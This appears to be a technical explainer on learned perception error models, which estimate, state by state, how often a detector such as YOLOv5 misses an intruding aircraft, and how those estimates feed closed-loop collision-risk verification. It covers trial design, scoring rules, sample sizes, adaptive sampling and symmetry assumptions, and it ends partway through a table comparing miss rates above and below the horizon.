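# Learned perception error models: estimating how often a detector misses a hazard, state by state

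## What a perception error model is and why safety analysis needs one

A perception error model is a mathematical stand-in for a sensor and the software that interprets its signals, such as a camera and a neural network. It takes the true state, such as the distance and relative height of another aircraft, and returns the errors the real system would tend to make in that state. Engineers use these models to test self-driving cars, autonomous aircraft and robots in simulation.

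The main error for collision risk is the false negative, or miss, in which the detector does not report a hazard that is present. A learned model of misses is a small function that gives the probability of a miss in each state. To build one, engineers run the real detector on many sampled states, record the hits and misses, and fit a curve or a small neural network to the results. Safety calculations can then use the function in place of the camera.

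### The closed loop

A miss does harm only through what the machine does next, so the analysis has to follow the whole cycle. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study a car that brakes automatically for an obstacle, and write the cycle as four equations. With the letters changed, and with the controller free to use other measurements besides the detector's answer, they are:

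- image: o = g(s, e)
- detection: z = D(o)
- control: u = c(z, s)
- next state: s′ = f(s, u)

Here s is the state, and e is everything else that affects the image, such as light, haze and background. The detector's output z is 1 if it reports the hazard and 0 if it does not. The next image depends on the new state s′, so each output affects later images. If the detector misses the obstacle in one frame, the car does not brake, and in the next frame it is closer to the obstacle and moving faster than if it had braked. A fixed set of test images does not capture this effect, so it cannot establish whether the system is safe.

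The controller and the vehicle's motion are fairly easy to model, since the controller is known code and the vehicle obeys known physics. The camera and the detector are much harder. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an aircraft taxiing down a runway. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state, its distance from the centre line and its heading error, but the camera image has 128 even after being shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Standard verification methods cut the input space into cells and check each one, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten divisions per input would make 100 cells for the state and 10¹²⁸ for the image. Nearly all of the image cells would hold noise, and nobody can specify in pixel values which ones look like a runway. Some methods avoid this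 problem by using an exact geometric mapping from state to image, but Katz and colleagues point out that complicated real scenes often have no such mapping. There is therefore no formula for whether the detector will see a hazard that is 50 metres below and 20 seconds away.

The remaining option is simulation, which repeatedly renders an image, runs the detector on it and moves the vehicle. This works, but it is slow. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) timed a driving simulation with a LiDAR (laser-ranging) detector on an ordinary processor. Each frame took 1.64 seconds with the real detector and 0.09 seconds with a learned substitute, which made the simulation roughly twenty times faster. Most of the saving came from dropping the detector rather than the rendering, and a graphics processor would have narrowed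 the gap.

Rendering has become much faster since then. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a generative model that produces camera images for driving tests in real time, and *AETHER* (2026) lists several simulators that reach real-time rates by reconstructing recorded scenes. *FlowSim* (2026) still describes generating and re-processing sensor images as a substantial burden. Even real time is slow for this purpose. A million aircraft encounters of 50 seconds each would occupy one real-time simulator for about 19 months, and a million may be far too few. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) considers a detector that is right 99% of the time, at 20 images a second, in a car that crashes only after a full second of misses. The chance of 20 misses in a row is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. This calculation assumes that frames are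 independent, but real misses tend to persist, so the true probability would be larger. It could still be far too small to estimate by simply repeating the simulation.

### A miss as a random event

The way out is to treat the miss as a yes-or-no random event whose probability depends on the state. Write ε = 1 for a miss and ε = 0 for a detection. The miss probability is then

m(s) = P(ε = 1 | s),

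and the detection probability is 1 − m(s).

The word "random" needs some defence, because a trained detector normally contains no chance at all: the same image gives the same answer every time. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, make the point formally. In their version of the loop the sensor, the detector, the controller and the dynamics are all deterministic functions. Chance enters only through e, which the world draws afresh from a probability distribution E. Many different images share one state, and the detector succeeds on some of them and fails on others. So m(s) is the share of images belonging to state s on which the detector fails, with each image weighted by how often it occurs:

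m(s) = P(D(g(s, e)) = 0), with e drawn from E.

Suppose that in some state the intruding aircraft appears against clear sky 70% of the time and against cluttered ground 30% of the time, and that the detector misses it in 10% of the clear-sky images and 60% of the cluttered-ground images. Then the probability of a miss in that state is m(s) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25.

If the aircraft flies only on days when the intruder has the ground behind it, m(s) rises to 0.6, even though the detector's weights have not changed. A miss probability depends on both the detector and the conditions it works in, which is why *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate probabilistic model for each environmental condition.

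The analyst also chooses the split between s and e. Moving the background into the state replaces the single value of 0.25 with two values, 0.1 and 0.6. If the analyst keeps adding variables, each state eventually corresponds to exactly one image, so m(s) can only be 0 or 1 and the state is as unwieldy as the image. A useful model has only two or three inputs, which means m(s) still averages over the variables left out.

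### The running example: an aircraft that must see another

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, built such a model for a camera-based "detect and avoid" system, which finds other aircraft and steers clear of them. The aircraft that carries the camera is the ownship, and the one it must avoid is the intruder. Five variables make up the state:

- p, which is 1 if an intruder is present and 0 if not;
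- h, the ownship's altitude minus the intruder's, in metres, so that h is positive when the intruder is below;
- ḣ, the relative vertical rate, in metres per second;
- a_prev, the controller's previous action;
- τ, the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.

At each one-second step the camera produces an image, which in this work comes from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. YOLOv5, a widely used neural network for finding objects in pictures, searches the image for aircraft. The version used here has 7.2 million adjustable parameters. It gives each candidate a confidence score and reports an aircraft if the score passes a threshold. The ownship then gets the rest of the state by interrogating the intruder electronically, so the camera contributes only one bit, which is whether it detected an intruder. Assuming that the intruder can reply is generous, because some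 aircraft may not carry a transponder. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) names gliders and ultralights as aircraft that may have to be detected with optical sensors for this reason.

The controller loosely follows ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for real aircraft. It has three possible outputs: climb at 8 metres per second, descend at 8 metres per second, or "clear of conflict", which commands nothing. It must build up vertical distance before τ reaches zero. The study counts a near mid-air collision when the aircraft are within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally at the same time. If both aircraft are in level flight at the same height, gaining 50 metres takes a little over six seconds at the full climb rate, and longer in practice because the aircraft's acceleration is limited. A detector that misses the other aircraft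 at τ = 35 therefore has plenty of later frames in which to detect it, but if the misses continue until τ = 5, no command can gain 50 metres in time.

Misses enter the loop through the first variable. The controller receives the perceived state

ŝ = [1 − ε, h, ḣ, a_prev, τ],

so a miss turns a present intruder into an absent one and leaves the controller with nothing to avoid. Corso and colleagues leave false alarms out of the model, on the ground that they make the system less efficient without adding to the risk of collision.

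The paper codes a miss as ε = 1, but its appendix sets the "success probability" of ε to the probability of detecting the intruder. Taken literally, the two conventions swap hits and misses. The fitted network also outputs a detection probability, d(s), so the miss probability to use is m(s) = 1 − d(s). For example, an output of 0.9 means a miss probability of 0.1.

Safety analysis needs a separate miss probability for each state, even though one overall figure is easy to measure. On 1,000 validation images, with intruders spread evenly over the camera's field of view, the baseline detector found 38% of them. The overall miss probability of 0.62 would be a poor guide to almost any particular moment, because an intruder at the start of an encounter may be too small for the camera to pick up, while one about to collide fills far more of the frame. The risk calculation also needs a value at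 every point on a grid of about 108,000 combinations of h, ḣ, τ and previous action. It finished in under ten seconds on one desktop processor, and no renderer could have supplied fresh images for every grid point in that time.

### From hand-made errors to learned ones

Most of the early work concerned cars. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) define a perception error model as an approximation of sensing and perception combined, which takes the list of objects actually on the road and returns the list the car would perceive, including errors. They set the errors by hand. For misses, they used a two-state chain that switches between "detected" and "not detected". Its adjustable parameters were the long-run share of time in each state and the average length of a stay in it.

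Such a model can be used to test how driving software would cope if its perception failed in a particular way. How often a given detector fails that way has to be estimated from data. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated detection rates by position around the car and by how much of the object was visible, using an open-source perception system and nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded street scenes.

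Hand-built and learned models overlapped in time. Sadeghi and colleagues list several learned sensor models from before 2020, including a 2016 statistical model of a radar and a 2019 generative network for combined camera and radar output. Their own model, a small neural network that stands in for a LiDAR detector, predicts both whether the detector finds an object and what position it reports. Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted their model to a YOLO detector's results on real traffic photographs.

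Researchers in formal verification developed much the same kind of model in a different way. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the perception network of a taxiing aircraft with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true state led to each estimated one over 11,108 test samples. Later work uses perception error models more widely. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) puts a learned LiDAR substitute into simulations of large-scale traffic, and *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) includes missed detections and measurement noise in the mathematics of control.

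### Three ways to put perception into a test

Piazzoni and colleagues set the error model beside the two alternatives: physical trials and synthetic sensor signals.

A physical trial tests the real vehicle in the real world, so perception doesn't need to be modelled. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, regard such tests as pivotal because simulations struggle to reproduce how sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings. But exhaustive trials, such as flying two aircraft at each other a million times, are impossible in practice and would put the public in danger.

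Testing the real detector on synthetic images removes the danger and allows any scene to be repeated exactly. But rendered images differ from real ones, so a detector may fail on one and succeed on the other. Newer tools address this gap directly. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns real driving recordings into test scenes that respond to the car, but still identifies the gap as the limit on what simulation can establish.

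An error model does not use images. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that photorealism may be unnecessary, because simulated perception only needs to be accurate in the same situations as real perception. Driving tests by Sadeghi and colleagues partly support this. The car had 60 collisions with other vehicles with the real LiDAR detector, 63 with the learned substitute, and only 23 with perfect knowledge of the scene. The substitute matched the detector less closely on median time between collisions, which was 63 seconds against the detector's 41, though perfect knowledge gave 471. The car also completed more of its routes with the substitute than with the real detector, because the substitute could not produce the false alarms that sometimes confused the planner.

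An error model still needs one of the other two methods for its data. Innes and Ramamoorthy had real photographs to learn from. The aircraft model has only X-Plane images, so its m(s) is the probability that YOLOv5 misses an aircraft in a flight simulator, and it will be wrong wherever the detector's miss rate differs on real images. The method also needs a system in which one component passes detections to another. End-to-end driving networks pass internal vectors to their planning layers instead, and for these *FlowSim* predicts the vectors, again without rendering.

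For a system that does have such a point, the work runs in this order:

1. Choose the range of states that matter, sample from it, and obtain an image for each sampled state.
2. Run the real detector on every image and record a hit or a miss.
3. Decide which state variables the model will take as inputs, and which symmetries to assume.
4. Fit a curve or a small neural network that returns m(s).
5. Put bounds on m(s), since a finite number of trials leaves it uncertain.
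6. Check whether misses in successive frames are independent, and extend the model if they are not.
7. Put m(s) into the closed loop in place of the camera and detector, and compute the risk.
8. Compare the results with those of the real detector, in states and conditions that the fitting did not use.

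## Running the detector on sampled states

In each trial, the analyst draws a state, fills in the rest of the scene, obtains an image of it, runs the detector on the image and scores the output as a hit or a miss. Corso and colleagues ran 10,000 trials. They drew states uniformly over the state space, made the images in X-Plane 11 and fed them to the baseline YOLOv5 network.

The network was trained on a separate set of 10,000 images from the airspace around Palo Alto airport in California. Detectors tend to do better on images they were trained on, so reusing the training set would have made m(s) too low.

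In the training images, the intruder is always in the camera's field of view. Samples from the whole state space include intruders that most forward-facing cameras could not see, such as one 300 metres below and one second away. These count as misses, but the 38% detection rate given earlier for the baseline detector excludes them because it was measured on intruders placed in view.

### Completing the scene

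Height and time do not fix a picture. To render one, the simulator needs the position and orientation of both aircraft, the type of intruder, the weather and the time of day. Corso and colleagues describe how they filled in the geometry for a related task, which was making extra training images in states where a miss adds most to the risk:

1. Draw the ownship's position and orientation uniformly in the airspace around Palo Alto.
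2. Set the intruder's altitude from the ownship's altitude and h.
3. Draw each aircraft's speed between 45 and 55 metres per second, and their relative heading between 120° and 240°, where 180° is head-on.
4. Place the intruder at the horizontal position that gives the required τ at those speeds and headings.

The third step has a large effect on what the camera sees. If the speeds are v₀ and v₁ and the relative heading is θ, the aircraft approach each other at

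v = √(v₀² + v₁² − 2v₀v₁ cos θ),

which runs from 78 to 110 metres per second over these ranges. At τ = 20 the intruder is therefore between about 1,560 and 2,200 metres away, and it fills twice as much of the picture at the near end as at the far end. A wider range of headings would matter far more. An ownship at 55 metres per second that overtakes an intruder at 45 closes at only 10, so at τ = 20 the intruder is just 200 metres ahead. The values of h and τ are the same as in the head-on case, but the detector's task is much easier.

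If the analyst completed the scenes this way, the miss probability at τ = 20 therefore applies to nearly head-on encounters at these speeds. In the earlier notation, the random draws in steps 1 and 3 are part of e, and the ranges are part of its distribution E. Corso and colleagues do not state which speeds and headings they used for the 10,000 error-model images. The ranges above would be a natural choice, since their simulated test encounters use them.

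Weather, background and aircraft type are nuisance variables, which means they affect detection but are not inputs of the model. Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *AVOIDDS*, measured how much they matter. They rendered 72,000 X-Plane images, split equally among six cloud types, three aircraft types and four regions, trained a YOLOv8 detector on 64,800 of them and tested it on the other 7,200. It missed 9.3% of the intruders overall, but the rate varied widely:

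| Condition | Intruders missed |
|---|---|
| Cessna Skyhawk | 15.6% |
| King Air C90 | 10.3% |
| Boeing 737-800 | 1.2% |
| Stratus cloud | 15.4% |
| High cirrus cloud | 7.0% |
| Closer than 150 m | 1.7% |
| 150 to 500 m | 4.0% |
| Beyond 500 m | 18.2% |

The detector missed Cessnas thirteen times as often as 737s, even though Smyers and colleagues placed the 737s farther away on average. Each of the three aircraft types made up a third of the sample, so the overall miss rate of 9.3% would apply to real traffic only if real traffic had the same mix.

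Intruders would also have to appear at the same distances in the images as in the encounters. Given the distributions from which Smyers and colleagues drew the range, only about 7% of their images should show an intruder more than a kilometre away. The encounters in the 2022 study start at a range of roughly four kilometres.

### Scoring a hit or a miss

The detector outputs boxes with confidence scores, and the analyst needs a rule for turning these into a hit or a miss. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) describe a common one in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. They discard every box whose confidence is below a threshold and process the rest from most to least confident. They compare each box with the labelled objects by "intersection over union", the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the best match reaches 0.5, they pair the box with that object. Any object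 left unpaired is a miss.

They applied the rule to 194,909 pedestrians in street photographs from 31 European cities, at four confidence thresholds. For three of their eight detectors, the percentage of pedestrians missed was:

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| MGAN | 15.1 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 47.0 |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 62.0 |

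Within each row, only the threshold changes; the photographs and the network's weights stay the same. Changing the threshold multiplies YOLOv12-S's miss rate by ten. It also changes the ranking, since YOLOv12-S has a lower miss rate than MGAN at 0.5 but a higher one at 0.75. Nobody would run a vehicle at a threshold of zero, because the detector would report all its detections, however low their confidence. The trials should use the same threshold as the vehicle.

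Ready-made summaries often use a different threshold from the one set in the aircraft. According to *YOLO Performance Metrics*, documentation from Ultralytics, the makers of YOLOv5 and its successors, the detection rate in the software's results table is measured at the threshold that best balances missed objects against false reports. For one current model, that is about 0.20. The confusion matrix from the same run counts every box above 0.001 by default.

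Detection rates can mislead even when two detectors are compared on the same test. Smyers and colleagues trained a second network on a small set of fair-weather images from Palo Alto alone. It detected more of the test intruders than the main network, 92.8% against 90.7%, but only 88.4% of its reports were correct, against 99.7%. Simulated encounters using the second network also produced more near mid-air collisions. If each detection rate was measured at that network's own best-balance threshold, the comparison is not fair because the two rates describe different settings.

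When an object is small, even a slight position error can make a detection fail the overlap test. If a distant aircraft fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels and the detector's box is off by two pixels in each direction, the boxes share 64 pixels out of 136, an overlap of 0.47, and the rule records a miss. The same two-pixel error on a box of 100 by 100 gives an overlap of 0.92. The controller in the aircraft system uses only whether the camera detected an aircraft, so an overlap rule would inflate m(s) at long range with misses that don't affect the flight. But without any location test, a box around a cloud would count as a hit even though the detector missed the aircraft.

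One compromise is to match boxes by the distance between their centres, as *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) does, and to set the maximum distance according to what the controller can tolerate. In one of their braking experiments, Cleaveland and colleagues used a version of YOLOv11 that classifies the whole image, so there were no boxes to match.

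Corso and colleagues do not report the threshold they used to separate hits from misses. Anyone repeating the work can easily store every box and its confidence, so that if the rule changes, they can rescore the trials without rendering them again.

### Simulator trials and labelled photographs

In a simulator the analyst chooses the state, so the state has no measurement error. The software can also use the intruder's position to draw the correct box without a human labeller. Smyers and colleagues labelled all 72,000 images this way. The drawback is that rendered images differ from real ones, as described earlier.

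With real photographs, someone has to label each object and measure the state, and the only states available are those the camera happened to record. Aircraft on a collision course, for example, are rare in recorded flights. The European study includes only pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall, because smaller ones lack the pose annotations it needed. Its data therefore can't be used to estimate the miss probability for people far enough away to appear smaller than that.

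Field data also mix causes together. *SAFARI* (2026), which describes a robotic inspection system, plots the detection rate per frame against distance for two classes of object on real missions. The classes differed in size, background, lighting and how often similar objects appeared in the detector's training data, and these effects could not be separated in the mission data. In a simulator, the analyst can change one factor and hold the others fixed.

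A further problem with recordings is that neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture. If the detector misses a pedestrian in front of a dark hedge, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a thirtieth of a second later. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of LiDAR detection, therefore counts the recorded sequence as the independent unit, unless someone has shown that the frames are independent. The difference can be enormous. If k frames come from each recording and their results have correlation ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as

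n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 10,000 frames from 50 recordings, 200 from each, with a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 165 independent trials. Simulated drives have the same weakness. Cleaveland and colleagues collected their images by driving towards a parked car at constant speed in the CARLA simulator, and frames from one such run share a road and a background. Trials with a fresh scene for each image avoid the problem.

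### How many trials are enough

Even ten thousand independent trials leave few for each region of the state space. In the aircraft study, the trials need to cover only h and τ, because the vertical rate and the previous action do not change the image. The risk calculation covers heights (h) from −300 to 300 metres and times (τ) from 0 to 41 seconds. Dividing each range into 20 bands gives 400 cells, with about 25 trials in each.

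The observed miss rate in a cell with n trials has a standard error of √(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the true miss rate. If m is 0.1 and the cell has 25 trials, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/25) = 0.06, more than half the true rate. About one in fourteen such cells would show no misses, since 0.9²⁵ is about 0.07. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 900 trials in the cell, or 360,000 over the whole grid.

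Confirming a low miss rate takes even more trials. If a cell's true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of m that makes this chance 0.05, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/n. Twenty-five trials with no misses are therefore consistent with a miss rate as high as about 0.12. Showing that the rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 trials with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss. (Exact limits for other counts come later, with the bounds on m(s).) Running 3,000 trials in each of the 400 cells would take 1.2 million images, 120 times as many as Corso and colleagues used.

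They could manage with fewer because they fitted a smooth function, which uses the results from each cell to inform the estimates for its neighbours. This helps where the miss rate changes gradually, but it cannot reveal a small pocket of misses between the sampled states. Even with the fitted function, 25 trials without a miss do not prove that the miss rate is below 0.001 unless the smoothness assumption is sound.

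### Letting earlier trials choose later ones

Uniform sampling also runs trials in states where the outcome is nearly certain, such as those with the intruder outside the field of view. An adaptive method uses the results so far to choose the state where the next trial would be most useful.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, applied this idea to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Each state is a glide slope (the angle of descent) from 1 to 7 degrees and a distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. X-Plane renders the view from that state, and the network fails if it misses the runway. The method also needs an operational model r(s), which describes how likely each state is in service. Moss and colleagues centred the glide slope on 3 degrees with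 a standard deviation of 0.5, and gave shorter distances more weight.

After each round, the method fits a surrogate to all the results so far. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a predicted miss probability m̂(s) for every state along with a standard deviation σ(s), which is larger in places far from any trial. Three selection rules then pick one new state each:

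- **Exploration** takes the state with the highest σ(s), weighted towards states that are likely in service.
- **Boundary refinement** takes the state with the highest m̂(s)(1 − m̂(s)) + 0.1σ(s), with the same weighting. The first term peaks at m̂(s) = 0.5, where the surrogate passes from predicting hits to predicting misses.
- **Failure sampling** draws a state at random from the region where m̂(s) + 0.1σ(s) is at least 0.5, favouring likely states and confident predictions of a miss.

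The weighting in the first two rules weakens over successive rounds, so the search starts with ordinary approaches and later expands to unusual ones.

After 333 rounds, the method had run 999 trials and found 571 misses. To estimate how often the detector would fail in service, Moss and colleagues laid a 500 by 500 grid over the two inputs, summed r(s) at the points where the surrogate predicted a miss, and divided by the sum over all points. The estimate was 0.0058 and had settled after just over 400 trials. Sampling directly from r(s) would have produced about six misses in 999 trials and an estimate with a standard error of roughly 40% of its value.

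Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure probability, so the evidence that the method is accurate comes from artificial problems with known answers. One of these has a failure region shaped like the runway detector's. With 999 trials on that problem, the adaptive method came within 1% of the true probability, while uniform sampling with the same kind of surrogate was off by 26%. All three rules seem to be needed. On a problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 trials, boundary refinement alone was off by 94%, which Moss and colleagues attribute to its focusing on one region. The three rules together were off by less than 4%.

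Applying the method to the aircraft model takes some care because the grid calculation assumes that the state alone determines the result. It counts each grid point as a certain miss or a certain hit, depending on whether m̂(s) reaches 0.5. If the unmodelled parts of the scene vary, m(s) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A detector that missed 10% of images in every state would then get an estimated failure probability of zero. For such cases, Moss and colleagues provide a second version that weights the observed results. When they tried it on a simulated decision problem with a failure probability of about 0.0004, 9% of its trials ended in failure, compared with 0.04% under ordinary sampling.

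Related methods use more information than whether each trial passed or failed. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) fits a Gaussian process to a continuous quantity that indicates failure when it crosses a limit. For a detector, that quantity could be the gap between the confidence score and the threshold, so a trial that barely passed would show that the detector was close to missing the hazard.

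### Averaging trials that were not chosen evenly

In the runway study, 57% of the trials were misses, while the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. The raw share is about a hundred times too high because the method was designed to find misses. *Active Testing* (2021) describes the same bias in machine-learning evaluation generally. Cases where a model's predictions are uncertain tend to be harder than average, so oversampling them will probably overstate the error.

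If an aircraft spends 95% of its time in region A, where the miss probability is 0.01, and 5% in region B, where it is 0.5, the true average is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345. Suppose an adaptive method runs 100 trials in A, with 1 miss, and 900 in B, with 450 misses. The raw miss rate is 451/1,000, or 0.451. Weighting each trial by r/q, the share of service time in its region divided by the share of trials there, corrects this. The weight is 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 in A and 0.05/0.9 = 0.0556 in B, so the weighted average is (1 × 9.5 + 450 × 0.0556)/1,000, or 0.0345. Uniform sampling needs these weights too, since aircraft do not spend equal time in every state. A later calculation uses the same weights to estimate the chance of a crash.

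The alternative is to estimate the miss probability separately in each state and average afterwards. In the example, 1/100 and 450/900 are the correct rates for the two regions however many trials each received. A perception error model can therefore learn from unevenly chosen states without weights, if its curve is flexible enough to fit both the heavily and the sparsely sampled parts of the state space. The choice of trials must also depend only on the state and past results. If the search also picks backgrounds or weather that fool the detector, the estimated miss rate within each state will be too high, and averaging over states will not correct it.

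For a fixed collection of photographs the weights take a slightly different form, because no image comes up twice. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, build on an existing formula for this case. Suppose that the analyst will label n images out of N, and picks the k-th with probability q_k from those that remain. Its result then gets the weight

v_k = 1 + (N − n)/(N − k) × (1/((N − k + 1)q_k) − 1).

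If every remaining image is equally likely to be picked, q_k is 1/(N − k + 1) and the weight is 1. An image that the method was more likely to pick gets a lower weight. The average of the weighted results is unbiased no matter how the method chose the images.

These weights work only if every image had some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the most uncertain case, like the first two rules in the runway study, gives all the others a probability of zero. The analyst then has to rely on the surrogate for the average, and any error in the surrogate carries over to that average. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues keep the weights usable by mixing a small share of uniform random choice into every selection, and the second version of the runway method can draw from its first two rules at random instead of taking the maximum.

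## Choosing the inputs: dropped variables and assumed symmetries

Once the trials are scored, the analyst chooses which state variables the fitted function takes as inputs. The function averages over any variable left out, but each added input spreads the same trials over more combinations of values.

The state in the aircraft study has five variables, and Corso and colleagues reduced them to two:

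- They fixed p at 1, because a miss can happen only when an intruder is present.
- They dropped the vertical rate ḣ and the previous action, on the ground that neither has any influence on the image.
- They replaced h with |h|, the height difference without its sign, because they expected the errors to be "roughly symmetric" about h = 0.

The fitted network therefore takes |h| and τ as inputs, so it returns the same miss probability for an intruder 100 metres above the ownship as for one 100 metres below.

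The first step follows from the definition of a miss. The paper argues briefly for each of the other two but reports no test of either. Its plot of the fitted model can't test mirror symmetry, because a function of |h| is mirror-symmetric regardless of the trial results.

### When dropping a variable is safe

Write k for the variables kept and d for those dropped. Dropping d loses nothing if

P(ε = 1 | k, d) = P(ε = 1 | k) for every k and d.

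This is conditional independence, meaning that once k is known, learning d does not change the probability of a miss. Innes and Ramamoorthy state much the same requirement for their driving model. In every state, the surrogate must have the same error as the real detector while using only the kept variables.

A variable that doesn't directly affect the image can still fail this condition if it is correlated with something that does. Vertical rate, for example, is correlated with camera tilt. An aircraft that climbs at 8 metres per second while flying forward at 50 follows a path about 9° above level, and a camera fixed to its frame tilts up by roughly as much. If the camera covers 24° above and below its axis, the lower edge of the picture moves from 24° below level to 15° below. An intruder 100 metres lower then leaves the picture at a range of about 370 metres instead of 225. At a closing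 speed of 100 metres per second, that is 3.7 seconds before the aircraft meet instead of 2.2. Neither leaves enough time to climb 50 metres, so dropping ḣ probably does little harm here, though it could matter with a narrower lens.

The previous action has a different problem. A climb command means the detector just saw the intruder, so conditions are probably favourable and the detector is more likely to see it again in the next frame. A later section covers the resulting runs of hits and misses.

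The argument also depends on the detector handling one image at a time, as YOLOv5 does. Many aircraft detectors use several. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes one that aligns two successive frames to cancel the camera's own motion, then searches both for aircraft. How far the intruder moves between the two frames depends partly on ḣ. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete collision avoidance system for drones built around this detector. In *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, James, Ford and Molloy (2019) required the aircraft to appear in 31 successive frames, about two seconds of video, to avoid false alarms. The result then depends on all the states the aircraft passed through in those two seconds. For detectors like these, the analyst should keep ḣ until a test shows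 that it makes no difference.

### What a symmetry gains and costs

Let g be the reflection that turns (h, τ) into (−h, τ). (Earlier the letter g stood for the camera.) The symmetry holds if

m(s) = m(g(s)) for every state s.

Replacing h with |h| drops only the sign of h, so it assumes that the miss is independent of the sign once |h| and τ are known. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) shows more generally that a test for this kind of symmetry can take the form of a test for conditional independence.

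Assuming symmetry in h lets trials at +h and −h count towards the same estimate. The grid of 400 cells with 25 trials each then becomes 200 cells with 50 each. For a miss probability of 0.3, the standard error in each cell falls from 0.092 to 0.065.

The cost is a bias wherever the two sides differ. If a share w of the pooled trials comes from +h, the fitted value approaches

w m(h) + (1 − w) m(−h).

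Suppose the miss probability is 0.2 for intruders above and 0.4 for intruders below. Pooling equal numbers of trials from each gives an estimate of 0.3, which is wrong for both, and more trials will not correct it. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) proves lower bounds on the error of any model whose built-in symmetry does not match the truth. For two mirrored states, h and −h, the smallest possible mean squared error is w(1 − w)(m(h) − m(−h))², where m is the miss probability and w is the fraction of trials in one of the states. In the example, w is 0.5, so the minimum is 0.01, a typical error of 0.1.

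Pooling can still be better when trials are scarce. With n trials on each side, it lowers the mean squared error if the two miss probabilities differ by less than about √(2m(1 − m)/n). For m = 0.3, this threshold is 0.13 with 25 trials per side, but only 0.02 with 900. With 25 trials per side, a slightly false symmetry can therefore give a more accurate estimate than no symmetry. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls an incorrect symmetry "necessarily detrimental to learning", which is right when data are plentiful but not always when they are scarce.

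The pooled model overstates misses on the easy side and understates them on the hard side. The understatement is worse for safety because collisions are more likely on the hard side. A cautious analyst could fit the two sides separately and use the larger miss estimate for each |h|.

Pooling also makes the model sensitive to uneven sampling, because a function of |h| cannot fit the two sides separately. If an adaptive method ran 90% of its trials on the harder side, the pooled value in the example would be 0.38 instead of 0.3.

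An assumed symmetry can be right in some states and wrong in others. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) classifies a symmetry separately at each state s. The symmetry is correct at s if the mirrored state can occur and has the same value, incorrect if the mirrored state can occur and has a different value, and "extrinsic" if the mirrored state never occurs. For example, an aircraft flying 200 metres above the ground never meets another 300 metres below it. The altitude symmetry is correct wherever the intruder and its mirror image are both outside the picture, since the detector is certain to miss both. It is most doubtful at long range, where the aircraft is small and the background matters most.

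### Sky above, ground below

An intruder above the ownship usually has the sky behind it, and one below usually has the ground. The background changes at the horizon, not exactly at h = 0. From 1,000 metres over flat country, the horizon lies about 1° below level, so an intruder two kilometres away can be up to 35 metres lower than the ownship and still appear against the sky. Near mountains, even a higher intruder may have ground behind it.

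Ground is a harder background than sky because it is full of detail. An older method looks for objects that move against the ground, but James and colleagues point out that an aircraft on a collision course may hardly move against it, while cars on the roads do. In ten head-on flights with the intruder at least 60 metres lower, their own system first detected it at an average range of 1,560 metres. They quote 2,527 metres for an earlier system working above the horizon. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the shorter range gives nearly ten seconds less warning, although the two systems and their tests also differed in other ways.

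Three other studies used the same system on both sides:

| Study | What it counted | Intruder above | Intruder below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Misses, real images | 41% | 64% |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Near collisions, simulation | 10% | 91% |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Near collisions, real flights | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Smyers and colleagues | Misses, X-Plane images | 8.3% | about 10% |

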